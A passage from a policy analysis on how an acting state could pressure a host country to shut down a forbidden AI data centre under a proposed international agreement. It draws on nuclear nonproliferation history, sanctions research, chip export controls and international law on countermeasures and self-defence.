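South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, began to pursue a nuclear bomb after the United States decided in 1970 to withdraw 20,000 of its troops from his country. To get the plutonium he needed, his government signed a contract with a French company in April 1975 for a reprocessing plant, which would separate plutonium from used reactor fuel. American officials calculated that the plant could produce 20 kilograms a year, enough for about three bombs of the type dropped on Nagasaki.

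American officials had learned of the negotiations in the autumn of 1974, and prepared carefully before confronting Park. Declassified cables in *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr, 2017) show that they first checked what other suppliers would do. A French official said there was little money in such sales, and that France would not object to a cancellation if someone covered the company's costs. Canada, which was selling South Korea a power reactor, needed no persuading, since India had used a Canadian reactor to prepare its nuclear test of 1974. American diplomats also got Seoul to agree that it could not reprocess fuel from American-supplied reactors without their consent.

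In late summer 1975 the American ambassador, Richard Sneider, asked South Korea to cancel its planned reprocessing plant. He had permission to warn that Congress would otherwise refuse loans for South Korea's reactors, and to offer talks about a shared regional plant. The South Koreans refused in September and again later that autumn. They said the plant was for research, and asked why Japan could have a much larger one. Sneider answered that Japan did not have a border with North Korea. But South Korea's ambassador in Washington admitted in October that his government might have to cancel if the Americans insisted.

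By November, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger's advisers suspected that Seoul was partly bluffing. They recommended more pressure, with a fallback proposal to postpone the plant so that Park could back down without embarrassment. On 2 December, Kissinger chose to increase the pressure.

How far the Americans went is still uncertain. Sneider asked one official whether South Korea would risk losing American technology, loans and a "vital partnership" that included security. Some participants said in interviews decades later that Washington had threatened to end the alliance itself, but Lanoszka found no document from the time that clearly contains such a threat. However, the British ambassador in Seoul recorded Sneider's account of his orders, which were to tell Park that the United States would end all economic aid and remove its nuclear weapons from South Korea.

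Meanwhile, South Korea was becoming less likely to get the French plant. According to *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers* (Choi and Lee, 2024), President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing wanted American help with missiles and a powerful computer, and delayed approving the project. In December the French company told a South Korean official that the president doubted the plant's peaceful purpose. Canada would not complete its reactor sale unless Seoul dropped the plant. Choi and Lee conclude that South Korea gave up the plant when it saw that France would not deliver, though they accept that American pressure was essential.

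In the last weeks, the two governments negotiated over what South Korea would get for cancelling the contract. The Diplomat's *South Korea's First Attempt at Going Nuclear* (2023) recounts that Seoul asked in December for "concrete information" about the nuclear help it would receive. Washington answered that cancellation had to come first. In a US Department of State (1976) cable of 14 January, Sneider reported that the deputy prime minister had asked him not to rush. Sneider replied that one meeting with the officials due from Washington should be enough. South Korea cancelled the contract that month. It got two rounds of talks on nuclear cooperation, and the Ford administration kept the remaining US troops in South Korea.

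The pressure had stopped a purchase, but the wider weapons programme continued for most of another year. Seoul formally suspended it only in December 1976, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2017). By then Jimmy Carter had won the American presidency after promising to withdraw all the troops, and Park still had his original reason for wanting a bomb. His government responded by setting up a new institute to study reprocessing. Lanoszka notes that breaches of the nuclear inspection rules continued into the early 1980s.

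### Taiwan, 1976–1988

Taiwan already had a Canadian reactor of the same model India had used. In 1972 American intelligence analysts thought it could produce enough plutonium for two weapons a year, but Taiwan had no way to extract the plutonium. In 1973 Taiwan told a visiting American team that it had dropped the idea of buying a reprocessing plant.

By mid-1976 Washington had evidence that Taiwan's Institute of Nuclear Energy Research was secretly seeking reprocessing technology anyway. Documents in *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) show that in September the Americans demanded that no reprocessing take place on the island. Within days Taiwan promised in writing to stop all such work, and its premier, Chiang Ching-kuo, repeated the promise to the American ambassador in person and then in public. He also offered to pay for American scientists to live in Taiwan and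 work anywhere in its nuclear programme. The ambassador preferred visits by teams of experts, partly because permanent residents might seem to insult the international inspectors.

The visits proved necessary early in 1977, when an American team and an international inspector found more suspicious work at the institute. The Diplomat's *Declassified US Attempts to Rein in Chiang Ching-kuo's Nuclear Ambitions* (2016) says that the inspectors had caught an attempt to use spent fuel outside the reactor site, in breach of the rules. Washington demanded that the institute switch from research useful for weapons to research on power generation, and Chiang agreed in April. The Taipei Times (2007) cites a memorandum to Carter reporting that Taiwan had closed a heavy-water reactor project and a laboratory for handling radioactive material. In 1978 the Americans saw signs of secret uranium enrichment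 and extracted another promise. Chiang complained that they treated Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate."

Even this did not end the work. *Defector reveals mini-nuke project against China*, in the Taipei Times, reports that Chang Hsien-yi, later the institute's deputy director, says the CIA approached him in 1982. He says he met its officers every two or three months, mostly to discuss what the government was buying. In January 1988 the Americans moved him out of Taiwan. Their officials then visited the institute and found a shielded room for handling spent fuel. The room broke Taiwan's earlier promises, although nobody had yet separated any plutonium. Washington insisted that Taiwan dismantle it and shut down the reactor. *Taiwan's 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability* (Farley, 2019) notes that Taiwan also handed over its heavy water. By the end of the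 year American officials had no serious worries left.

Taiwan depended heavily on the United States and accepted American inspectors, yet twelve years passed between Chiang's promise and a result that Washington trusted. The inspectors missed some things that one well-placed informant knew, and could not settle others.

### Israel and Pakistan

Israel also accepted American visits, but on terms much less favourable to the visitors. In late 1960 American intelligence identified a reactor that Israel was building near Dimona with French help. President John F. Kennedy wanted regular inspections, and in May 1963 he warned the prime minister, David Ben-Gurion, that American support would be in serious danger without reliable information about the site. Ben-Gurion's successor, Levi Eshkol, agreed to visits that summer.

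American teams toured Dimona roughly once a year from 1964 to 1969 and reported no evidence of weapons work. But the Israelis controlled the timing, kept the tours short and concealed the underground plant for extracting plutonium. Washington gained leverage after the 1967 war, because France had stopped selling arms to Israel and Israel wanted American Phantom jets. In 1968 a Pentagon official, Paul Warnke, tried to make the sale of the jets depend on nuclear restraint, but President Lyndon Johnson overruled him. The visits ended after Richard Nixon and Golda Meir reached a private understanding in September 1969. As historians reconstruct the understanding, Israel would neither test nor announce a weapon, and Washington would stop pressing Israel about its nuclear program.

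Pakistan got further despite real penalties. In 1976 Kissinger offered it attack aircraft if it gave up a French reprocessing plant, and France withdrew from that deal in 1978. By then Pakistan was building centrifuges to enrich uranium. The engineer A. Q. Khan had taken the designs from the Netherlands, and the parts came from so many European firms that no single supplier could stop the programme. Carter cut off most aid in April 1979 under one of the new laws.

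The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, and Washington needed Pakistan as a route for weapons to the Afghan resistance. In 1981 the Reagan administration agreed on a six-year aid package worth $3.2 billion, Congress suspended the sanctions law for Pakistan, and the United States sold it forty F-16 fighters. A 1985 law required the president to certify each year that Pakistan had no nuclear device. Presidents did so until 1990, when George H. W. Bush refused and aid stopped again. Soviet troops had left Afghanistan the year before. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

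### Why two gave way and two did not

| Case | What Washington could withhold | Other sources open to the host | American interests at stake | The project when pressure began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | loans, reactors, military protection | none, once France and Canada refused | a stable Korean peninsula | a signed contract, nothing built |
| Taiwan | nuclear cooperation, military protection | few | better relations with Beijing, which favoured pressure | a working reactor, no plutonium separated |
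| Israel | diplomatic support, later aircraft | France, until 1967 | domestic support for Israel, rivalry with Moscow | a reactor under construction |
| Pakistan | aid and arms | many small suppliers of parts | after 1979, the war in Afghanistan | a contract for one plant, then its own centrifuges |

Dependence alone does not explain the results. Pakistan relied more on American money and arms after 1981 than before, and Israel relied more on American aircraft in 1968 than in 1963. In both cases Washington had gained leverage but used less of it, because it wanted something else from the same government. An acting state might also hold back from pressing a host to close a data centre if the host provided it with a naval base or bought its weapons.

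Suppliers made a large difference too. A lecture by Drezner, posted by MIT, lists the absence of "black knights" among the conditions for successful sanctions. Black knights are outside states that replace whatever the sanctions cut off. France could have played that part for South Korea, and Washington had to offer it help with missiles to prevent this. Drezner also lists a well-defined demand as a condition. "Cancel this contract" was easy to understand and check, but Taiwan's promise to avoid all activities relating to reprocessing left its scientists a lot of room.

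South Korea was also an easy case because nothing had been built yet, and cancelling an order is easier than dismantling a finished plant. The equivalent stage for a data centre is when the host orders the chips or applies for a grid connection. Sneider needed about five months to get his answer. In that time the example site, once running, could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

Four cases are too few to rank these conditions with any confidence, and all of them involve the same acting state.

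### Access to chips

American companies design most of the world's advanced AI chips, so the United States can offer or refuse them much as it once did reactors. In the 1970s it also supplied most of the enriched uranium on the market outside the communist countries, which is partly why South Korea was so vulnerable. But chips keep working after the supplier cuts off their owner, unlike a reactor, which stops without fresh fuel. An ally with 20,000 chips in place could finish its training run under a complete embargo, so the threat of one matters mainly to a government that wants many more chips later.

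The United Arab Emirates is such a government. Its leading AI company, G42, had close ties to Chinese suppliers, including Huawei, and American officials made clear that it would have to choose between Chinese and American technology. In late 2023 G42 said that it was phasing out Chinese hardware, and its investment arm later sold its holdings in China, including shares in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024 under a security agreement that the two companies had worked out with both governments. G42 gave up something of value before it received most of the chips. Outsiders can confirm the share sales fairly easily, but it is much harder for them to check whether any technology or data still reached Chinese partners, because the security agreement is not public.

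During a visit by President Trump in May 2025, the United States and the UAE announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, about 180 times the example site's consumption. In November the US Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to G42 and the same number to Humain, a Saudi state-backed company. Both buyers had to meet security and reporting requirements. Each allotment is larger than the example site, even if a GB300 is counted as equal to an H100. Because the chips arrive in batches, the seller can withhold the next batch if the buyer breaks the terms. This is probably a better guarantee than any promise, but it weakens as the buyer gets closer to having all the chips it needs.

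In July 2025, American officials were considering restrictions on chip sales to Malaysia because they suspected that smugglers were sending Nvidia chips through the country to China. The Malaysian trade ministry responded that month by requiring a permit and 30 days' notice for the export or transit of advanced American AI chips. Honest exporters will apply for permits, but customs officers have to open crates to catch the others, and a published rule is no evidence that they do. The permit requirement also doesn't stop Chinese customers from renting chips that stay in Malaysia, a gap that the American rules of November 2026 are meant to narrow.

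Washington got the most from the Netherlands, though slowly. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. In 2018 American officials began pressing the Dutch government to keep these machines out of China, and the government has withheld the export licence since 2019. The Americans had leverage partly because ASML depends on American components, including the light sources it makes in San Diego, which gave Washington a legal basis for controlling the exports itself.

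The Dutch reached an understanding with the United States and Japan in January 2023 and extended their restrictions to some older machines that September. Chinese factories had plenty of time to prepare. China accounted for almost half of ASML's machine sales in the first quarter of 2024, and most of those machines were models that were still legal to export. Compliance is unusually easy to verify for the newest machines, because each one is the size of a bus and needs ASML's engineers to install it. Knowledge is easier to move, and Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype of one of the newest machines with the help of former ASML engineers, although it had not yet produced working chips.

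## Sanctions, supply cut-offs and inducements against other states

A rival or non-aligned host has less to lose from a quarrel with the acting state than an ally does, and it can often trade with other states instead. Governments have imposed sanctions on such countries for over a century, and researchers' estimates of how often sanctions succeed range from 4% to 56%.

### How often sanctions work

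Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues made the best-known count of how often sanctions succeed in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007). They divided 174 cases that began between 1914 and 2000 into 204 episodes, because some cases had several targets or changed their aims. They scored each episode from 1 to 4 on how far the sanctioning government achieved its goal, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success, so a partly achieved goal and a modest contribution were enough. Seventy episodes (34%) succeeded by this measure. Hufbauer's *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed* (2014) extended the count to 224 episodes and again found that about a third succeeded. The United States did worse when it acted alone, succeeding in 11 of 54 attempts since 1970.

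Modest demands, such as the release of a political prisoner, succeeded about half the time, but attempts to weaken a country's military or force some other major policy change succeeded only 30% of the time. A government that tolerates a company's data centre for the sake of the investment might see closing it as a modest concession, but one that has staked its security on the project won't.

Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, re-examined an earlier edition of the study, which listed 40 successes in 115 cases. He accepted only five of the 40 as successes. He argued that force or the threat of force had settled the dispute in 18 of the others. In eight he found no evidence that the target had made the concession, six were not economic sanctions as he defined them, and three were unclear. Kimberly Ann Elliott, who had worked on the original study, disputed the recount, and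 Pape defended it in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*.

*Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) covers many more cases, 1,412 in total. In 567 of them, a government threatened sanctions but never imposed any.

| Count | Cases | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hufbauer and colleagues | 204 episodes | goal at least partly achieved, with a real contribution from sanctions | 34% |
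| Pape | 115 cases | the target conceded because of sanctions, not force | 4% |
| Morgan and colleagues, strict | 1,412 threats and sanctions | the target gave in, at least partly | 27%, or 37.5% of known outcomes |
| Morgan and colleagues, broad | the same | negotiated settlements count too | 41%, or 56% of known outcomes |

### Why the counts differ

Hufbauer and Pape differ mainly over how to treat cases that involved force. Hufbauer and colleagues found nine successes against targets whose relations with the sanctioning government were already hostile. Seven of these, including both world wars, also involved military force or the threat of it. Pape's figure is therefore more relevant to an acting state that wants to know whether sanctions can replace a strike, while Hufbauer's higher figure is more relevant if the state plans to combine sanctions with a military threat.

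The political scientist David Baldwin suggests the two sides are partly talking about different things. Pape asks whether sanctions work on their own, and says he is not comparing them with war. A government has to make that comparison, and a method that usually fails may still be the best one available.

The larger dataset has higher rates partly because 48% of its cases are purely trade disputes, and governments settle tariff disputes more readily than they abandon weapons programmes. But it also includes the successful threats that, as Drezner argued, other records miss.

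Morgan and Kobayashi (2021), in *Talking to the Hand*, explain this with a model in which weak hosts give in soon after sanctions begin and tough hosts never do. The acting state can't tell which kind it faces. Suppose that closing the site is worth 10 to the acting state, and that sanctions cost it 1 if the host gives in quickly and 3 if the host never does. Sanctioning a weak host gains it 9 and sanctioning a tough one loses it 3, so it breaks even on average if one refusing host in four is weak. Weak hosts bluff by refusing, but only until they make up a quarter of the hosts that refuse. If more of them bluffed, the acting state would always impose sanctions and they would gain nothing by bluffing.

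In an example with 100 threatened hosts, 70 are weak and 30 are tough. Sixty weak hosts give in to the threat, while the other ten bluff by refusing, as do all 30 tough hosts. If the acting state sanctions half of the 40 that refuse, it sanctions five weak hosts, which then give in, and 15 tough ones, which don't. (Half is the right share if a weak host would gain as much from a successful bluff as it would lose from brief sanctions.) A researcher who counted only imposed sanctions would record a success rate of 25%, although the policy worked on 65 of the 100 hosts. With 40 weak hosts instead of 70, imposed sanctions would still succeed 25% of the time, but the policy would work on only 30 hosts. The success rate of imposed sanctions is therefore a poor measure of how well threats work.

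The real gap seems to be smaller. On the broad definition, 262 of the 567 cases that never went beyond a threat succeeded (46%), compared with 314 of the 845 in which governments imposed sanctions (37%). Morgan and Kobayashi tested the model's more detailed predictions, such as that threats work better when sanctions would cost the threatening government little, and found no support for them. Threats often work, but the reason is uncertain.

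None of the three counts includes countries that obeyed a rule because they expected to be punished for breaking it. Morgan and colleagues excluded standing legal threats against countries that comply, because counting them all would have made threats look far too effective. The counts therefore omit the countries that Miller believes American law deterred from starting nuclear programmes.

The lower figures are probably the better guide for a hostile host that already has a working site. If it built the site knowing the penalties, it has already decided that it can bear them or that nobody will impose them.

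### A chip embargo on a working site

An embargo leaves a site's existing chips running, but it stops the host from adding more and makes repairs harder. A post by MIRI on countries outside its proposed agreement relies on their chips gradually breaking down and becoming obsolete. How well an embargo works therefore depends on how quickly this happens.

When Meta trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 H100s in 2024, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted training about 220 times in 54 days. At that rate, the example site would have about 720 faults in the 145 days it needs for a 10^26 FLOP run. Even if each fault destroyed a chip and the host had no spares, the site would lose less than 4% of its capacity. It would take about seven years to lose half, although older chips may fail faster.

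Better training methods could more than make up for the loss of chips. If the computation needed to train a given model falls by two-thirds each year, and the host can learn the new methods, a site that loses 9% of its chips over a year can train that model about 2.7 times as fast at the end of the year as at the start. An embargo therefore needs to be combined with the draft's restrictions on research.

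Sanctions of any kind work slowly compared with how fast the site can train models. Hufbauer and colleagues found that successful episodes lasted 4.4 years on average and failed ones 8.4 years. In 4.4 years the site could complete eleven training runs of 10^26 FLOP, and it would pass the draft's ceiling for new training in the first 35 hours. Morgan and colleagues give a shorter average of 2.43 years, but they include trade disputes and treat a threat as over if nobody repeats it within a year.

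Even if an embargo works slowly, it can keep a site of 20,000 chips from growing to 200,000 and stop the host from re-equipping after a strike. It can make the site a poor investment if the owner hoped to rent it out for years. The acting state can also offer to lift the embargo later in exchange for concessions. An embargo may also deter other governments. Hufbauer and colleagues cite a study by Petrescu which found that sanctions imposed over one military conflict modestly reduced the chance that the target, or countries in a similar position, would start another within five years.

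Hufbauer et al. advise governments to impose sanctions at full strength from the start, because gradual pressure gives the target time to find other suppliers and rally its public. Drezner replies that this undervalues the threat of harsher sanctions later. An acting state could combine the threat with full-strength sanctions by agreeing a severe package with its partners before anyone builds a site, and publishing how soon after a violation it would take effect. The state would then not have to spend the first months of a training run assembling a coalition.

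### Electricity, money and customers

The host may not care much about a chip embargo. Hufbauer and colleagues estimate that sanctions that brought about major policy changes outside the military field cost the target 5.5% of national income on average, against 0.7% for those that failed. For a country with a national income of $500 billion, 5.5% is $27.5 billion a year, or 44 times the price of the site's chips. Sanctions on that scale have to hit the whole economy, including people with no connection to the data centre.

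Cutting off the site's electricity would stop it at once, but a foreign government can seldom do this without force. A neighbour that exports power or gas to the host could stop the supply, but most national grids could still provide the 28 megawatts the site needs by cutting off other users. Hospitals and homes would probably lose power before the site did. The host could also run the site on diesel generators, which would need roughly 170,000 litres a day, or about five road tankers' worth.

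Banks can act within days. From 2005 the US Treasury made foreign companies choose between doing business with a sanctioned country and using the American financial system, and many chose the financial system. Hufbauer and colleagues found that financial sanctions alone succeeded in 36% of episodes and trade sanctions alone in 25%, but many of the financial cases were cuts in aid to friendly governments, so the comparison overstates how well financial sanctions work. A freeze on payments could stop the host from buying servers or paying foreign engineers, though it wouldn't recover chips the host has already bought.

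American export rules can also apply to the companies that run a data centre abroad. According to a law firm's overview published by Mondaq in 2026, data-centre operators in other countries break American law if they knowingly buy chips exported without the required licence. The civil penalty can be twice the value of the transaction, or $1.25 billion for the example site's chips. That should worry an international company, but an army that runs its own data centre has no American business to lose. Bills before Congress in 2026 would require exported chips to report their location, which might help to find future sites.

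Cloud computing, in which customers use distant chips over the internet, gives the acting state quick leverage only if the forbidden project rents its chips in a country that belongs to the agreement. That country can then close the account in minutes. Under MIRI's proposal, members would check how their own chips are used, partly for this reason. If the chips are in the host state, members can only forbid their companies to rent them, which would barely affect a host that trains models for itself.

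A patron may replace whatever the acting state cuts off. Hufbauer and colleagues found that sanctions episodes lasted more than 13 years on average when a major power helped the target, compared with less than six without such help. In 2014, the political scientist Bryan Early reported a study of nearly a hundred American sanctions cases. If even one country greatly increased its trade with the target, the sanctions' chance of success that year fell by 30%. These countries were often close American allies whose companies had seen an opportunity.

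Chips are harder to replace than most goods because few companies can make them. MIRI argues in a post that if the United States, China and their close allies joined an embargo, no other country could make chips of the same quality. A patron could then supply only what it already had in stock. If China were the patron, it could send its own chips, and the embargo would be much less effective. Oil, food and credit have many more sources, so the target state would get around the broader sanctions first.

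### Paying for closure

The acting state can also offer the host inducements, such as lifting existing sanctions. Hufbauer and colleagues recommend inducements particularly when the host has a lot at stake, because they reduce what it would lose by closing the site when sanctions alone can't do enough harm to make it comply.

When a state pays a host to dismantle a site, whichever side acts first risks getting nothing in return. The usual solution is to divide the exchange into steps, so that neither side loses much if the other stops. This works best if each side can reverse its latest step. Payment may also encourage other governments to build sites in order to be paid to close them.

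### North Korea, 1993–2006

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not admit the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors until 1992. It told them it had separated a little plutonium once, in 1990. Their samples suggested it had done so several times, and in February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection of two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and in March it gave the three months' notice the treaty requires for withdrawal. After talks with American officials, it suspended the notice in June, one day before it would have taken effect.

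In May 1994 North Korea began to unload about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor at Yongbyon, in a way that destroyed evidence of how much plutonium it had already made. The rods contained enough plutonium for perhaps five bombs. The United States sought United Nations sanctions, which North Korea said would mean war, and the Pentagon prepared plans to bomb Yongbyon. In June former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang, where Kim Il Sung agreed to a freeze while the two governments negotiated. They signed the Agreed Framework in October.

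| Stage | North Korea's part | The American part |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | freeze the reactor, the plutonium plant and two larger reactors under construction, with inspectors watching | supply up to 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year and arrange the building of two power reactors |
| With much of the new plant built, but no key nuclear parts delivered | allow full inspection, including of its past plutonium work | deliver the nuclear parts |
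| As the new reactors are finished | send the fuel rods abroad and dismantle the old plants | complete both reactors |

The order of the steps gave each side some protection. North Korea could restart Yongbyon if the oil stopped, and the United States could withhold the nuclear parts, without which the new reactors could not run. But the order also delayed for years an answer to the question that had started the crisis, which was how much plutonium North Korea already had.

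Both sides fell behind. Oil often arrived late, and the consortium building the reactors poured the first concrete only in August 2002, although one reactor was due to be finished in 2003. Meanwhile, North Korea had been buying equipment to enrich uranium. After American officials confronted it about this in October 2002, the consortium stopped the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003. It claimed it needed to give only one more day's notice because it had used up the rest of the notice period in 1993. It then separated the plutonium from the stored rods.

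In September 2005, at talks among six countries, North Korea promised to abandon its nuclear weapons. That same month the US Treasury accused Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau, of laundering money for North Korea. The bank froze about $25 million of North Korean funds, and other banks began to refuse North Korean business for fear of the same treatment. After one more round in November, North Korea boycotted the talks for over a year, citing the frozen money, and it tested a nuclear device in October 2006. The financial pressure hurt North Korea quickly, but it began just as American diplomats were trying to carry out the September agreement.

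The Agreed Framework failed to keep North Korea from getting nuclear weapons, but it did limit the country's plutonium production. The plutonium plant stood idle for eight years, and North Korea never finished the two larger reactors, which could have made enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year. Freezing a data centre would achieve less, because an intact data centre could resume training within days, whereas North Korea needed months to turn its stored fuel rods into usable plutonium.

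### Libya, 1992–2011

In 1992 the United Nations Security Council imposed sanctions on Libya for refusing to hand over two suspects in the 1988 bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. Libya surrendered the men in April 1999, and the council suspended its sanctions. The United States kept its own, which were older and broader.

In August 2003 Libya agreed to pay up to $10 million for each of the 270 people killed in the Lockerbie bombing. For each victim, it would release $4 million when the United Nations permanently lifted its sanctions, another $4 million when the United States lifted its own, and $2 million when the United States removed Libya from its list of state sponsors of terrorism. Because Libya paid only after each step, it did not have to trust a promise of relief.

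Libyan officials began secret talks with Britain and the United States about their weapons programmes in March 2003, just before the invasion of Iraq. In October the United States and its partners intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, announced in December that he would give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. American aircraft collected the most sensitive nuclear equipment and documents in January 2004. The United States lifted most of its trade sanctions that April and removed Libya from its terrorism list in 2006.

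Officials in the Bush administration credited the war in Iraq with persuading Libya to give up its nuclear programme, whereas others pointed out that Libya had offered to discuss its chemical weapons in 1999, when sanctions were already hurting its oil industry. Hufbauer and colleagues stress the promise to lift sanctions. All three explanations are plausible, and we can't tell from one case how much each factor mattered. Libya also lost little by giving up the programme, because it had not yet enriched any useful amount of uranium and much of the equipment was still in crates.

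When Gaddafi tried to crush an uprising in 2011, NATO aircraft attacked his forces under a United Nations mandate to protect civilians, and rebels killed him that October. In March, North Korea's foreign ministry had already called the disarmament deal a trick to make Libya easier to invade. Libya's programme probably would not have produced a bomb by then, and the deal did not formally guarantee the government's survival. But any government that considers trading away a weapon now knows that Gaddafi gave up his programme and was later attacked and killed.

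### What an AI bargain could offer

MIRI's post proposes that members of the agreement get access to its computing clusters for beneficial uses, along with technical help and a contribution towards monitoring costs for poorer countries. Scher and colleagues also mention security as a possible benefit. If the host wants AI for its hospitals and businesses, supervised access could give it most of what its own site would provide. If every member gets the same access, a government gains nothing by building a forbidden site first.

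Money should not be the main obstacle. Replacing the example site's chips at 2025 prices would cost $625 million, less than a sixth of what the consortium expected to spend on North Korea's reactors (more than $4 billion).

The coalition can also supply computing in stages. It can open an account on the day the host switches off its site, enlarge it every month and close it within seconds if the host cheats. But the coalition should insist on a complete shutdown from the first day, because removing half of the chips would only lengthen a run of 10^26 FLOP from 145 days to 290. It could check the shutdown by watching the electricity supply. The host could then declare the chips and move them in batches under monitoring.

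The host is in a weaker position than North Korea was, because it would depend on an account that others can close and would find it hard to take the chips back. Under MIRI's draft, a country that withdraws must spend twelve months helping to disable its clusters and can still face protective actions afterwards. A neutral country could perhaps hold the chips and return them if the coalition broke its promises, but the coalition would then have to accept that the site might reopen.

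Supervised computing would appeal less to a host that wants AI for its armed forces, or wants to be free of American and Chinese control. The supervisors would see what it was doing and would probably forbid the work it cared about most. Such a host would want a promise about its security. After what happened to Libya, it would have good reason to doubt that the promise would be kept once it had given up the chips.

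## What international law allows

Most of the pressure described so far needs no legal excuse. A government may usually cut aid, reduce diplomatic contact or refuse to sell chips, because it has no legal duty to provide these things to the host. Lawyers call such unfriendly but lawful acts retorsion. The acting state does need a legal excuse to do something it has promised not to do, such as break a trade agreement or bomb the site.

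### Suspending the agreement

The acting state can first stop carrying out the agreement that the host has broken. The general rules are in the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which the United States never ratified but largely accepts as customary law. Article 60 applies to a "material breach", which means repudiating a treaty without legal grounds or violating a provision essential to its purpose. Running 20,000 unmonitored chips would surely qualify under an agreement meant to limit computing.

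If the treaty has only two parties, the injured one may suspend or end it. If it has more than two, the other parties may suspend or end it by unanimous agreement, either for the host alone or for everyone. A party specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the host. Any other party may also suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes the position of all the parties. A breach of limits on AI would do this, since each government accepts the limits only because the others do.

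Suspension does nothing to close the site. It frees the acting state to build a forbidden site of its own, which adds to the danger if superintelligence is dangerous wherever it is built. It is more useful for withdrawing benefits, such as the host's access to shared computing.

It is also slow, because the state must notify the other parties and normally wait three months, in which time the example site could do about 6 × 10^25 FLOP of training. If anyone objects, the parties must look for a peaceful settlement, and after another twelve months any of them can start formal conciliation. There is an exception for "special urgency", and an AI agreement could set its own faster procedure. A state that knows about the breach and carries on as if nothing had happened can lose the right to invoke the breach, so a government that prefers to negotiate quietly should put its objection in writing.

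### Countermeasures

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act, not involving force, that international law permits in response to another state's breach. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules in *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The text isn't a treaty, but courts give it weight. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) relied on an earlier draft in 1997, in a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube.

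The response need not concern the same subject as the broken promise, so the acting state could suspend a trade treaty or the host's landing rights because of a data centre. But the response must be in proportion to the injury, which is easier to show if the subjects are related. In 1978 arbitrators accepted an American threat to stop some Air France flights after France had obstructed a Pan Am service to Paris.

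The acting state must first call on the host to comply and offer to negotiate, although it may take urgent steps to preserve its rights. Its measures may target only the host, and only to obtain compliance or reparation, not to punish. They should be reversible as far as possible, and they must end once the host has met its obligations, which matches Schelling's advice that a state using coercion should stop inflicting pain when its opponent gives in.

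According to the Commission's commentary, *Countermeasures*, a state that acts on its own assessment of a breach does so at its own risk. If the suspected data centre turns out to be an aluminium smelter, the acting state has itself broken international law and owes reparation.

Countermeasures may never include the threat or use of force, so bombing the site's substation cannot be a countermeasure, however serious the breach. Cyber sabotage is harder to classify. Lawyers widely treat an operation that physically destroys equipment as force, so burning out the chips has little chance of qualifying as a countermeasure. They disagree about an operation that only interrupts the computing, and a temporary interruption has a reasonable chance of qualifying.

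A government might instead plead necessity, which can excuse a breach that was the only way to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril". MIRI's argument about extinction seems to fit this plea. But the act must not seriously impair an essential interest of the host state, and necessity cannot excuse breaking a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that states cannot agree to set it aside. Lawyers usually cite the ban on aggression as an example. Necessity might therefore excuse some hacking, but probably not an air strike.

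### The Security Council

Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter gives the Security Council much wider powers. It can declare a threat to international peace, order every UN member to impose sanctions, and authorise force. A threat to peace need not involve an armed attack or a broken treaty, so the Council could act against a host that never joined the AI agreement. In Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, it required all states, including those that had not signed the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, to keep these weapons from private groups. It could adopt a similar rule for large training runs.

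The obstacle to a Security Council resolution is political. It needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France, so the Council cannot act against a host that is one of these five or is protected by one. Hathaway, Brower and colleagues (2013), in *Consent-Based Humanitarian Intervention*, describe how China and Russia blocked action over Syria, where an estimated 40,000 people had died by late 2012. They also count at least eight interventions since the UN's founding that states called humanitarian and carried out without the Council's approval.

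If the United States and China led the coalition, as MIRI hopes, Russia, France or the United Kingdom could still veto a Security Council resolution, though most coalitions start with more potential vetoes against them. An acting state would do well to ask the Council for a general rule before anyone finds a site, because no permanent member would yet have a client state to protect.

### Self-defence before an attack

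Without the Council's approval or the host's consent, a state may lawfully use force only in self-defence. Article 51 of the Charter preserves this right "if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. The state must immediately report its actions to the Council.

Lawyers have argued for decades about whether a state must be attacked before it can use force in self-defence. Many governments read Article 51 of the UN Charter literally and think so. Others think the Charter preserved an older right to act against an imminent attack. They trace that right to 1837, when British forces crossed the Niagara River into the United States and burned the *Caroline*, an American steamer that had supplied rebels in British-ruled Canada. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, answered that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant,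 overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and that its forces had done nothing unreasonable or excessive.

In 2002 the George W. Bush administration argued that imminence must be defined more broadly when an enemy could strike without warning. On this view, a state may act at its last real chance to prevent an attack, even if nobody knows when the attack would come. In 2004 a panel of experts appointed by the UN secretary-general rejected this broader definition. It accepted force against an imminent attack but wanted states to take more distant threats to the Security Council.

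### Is a training run an attack?

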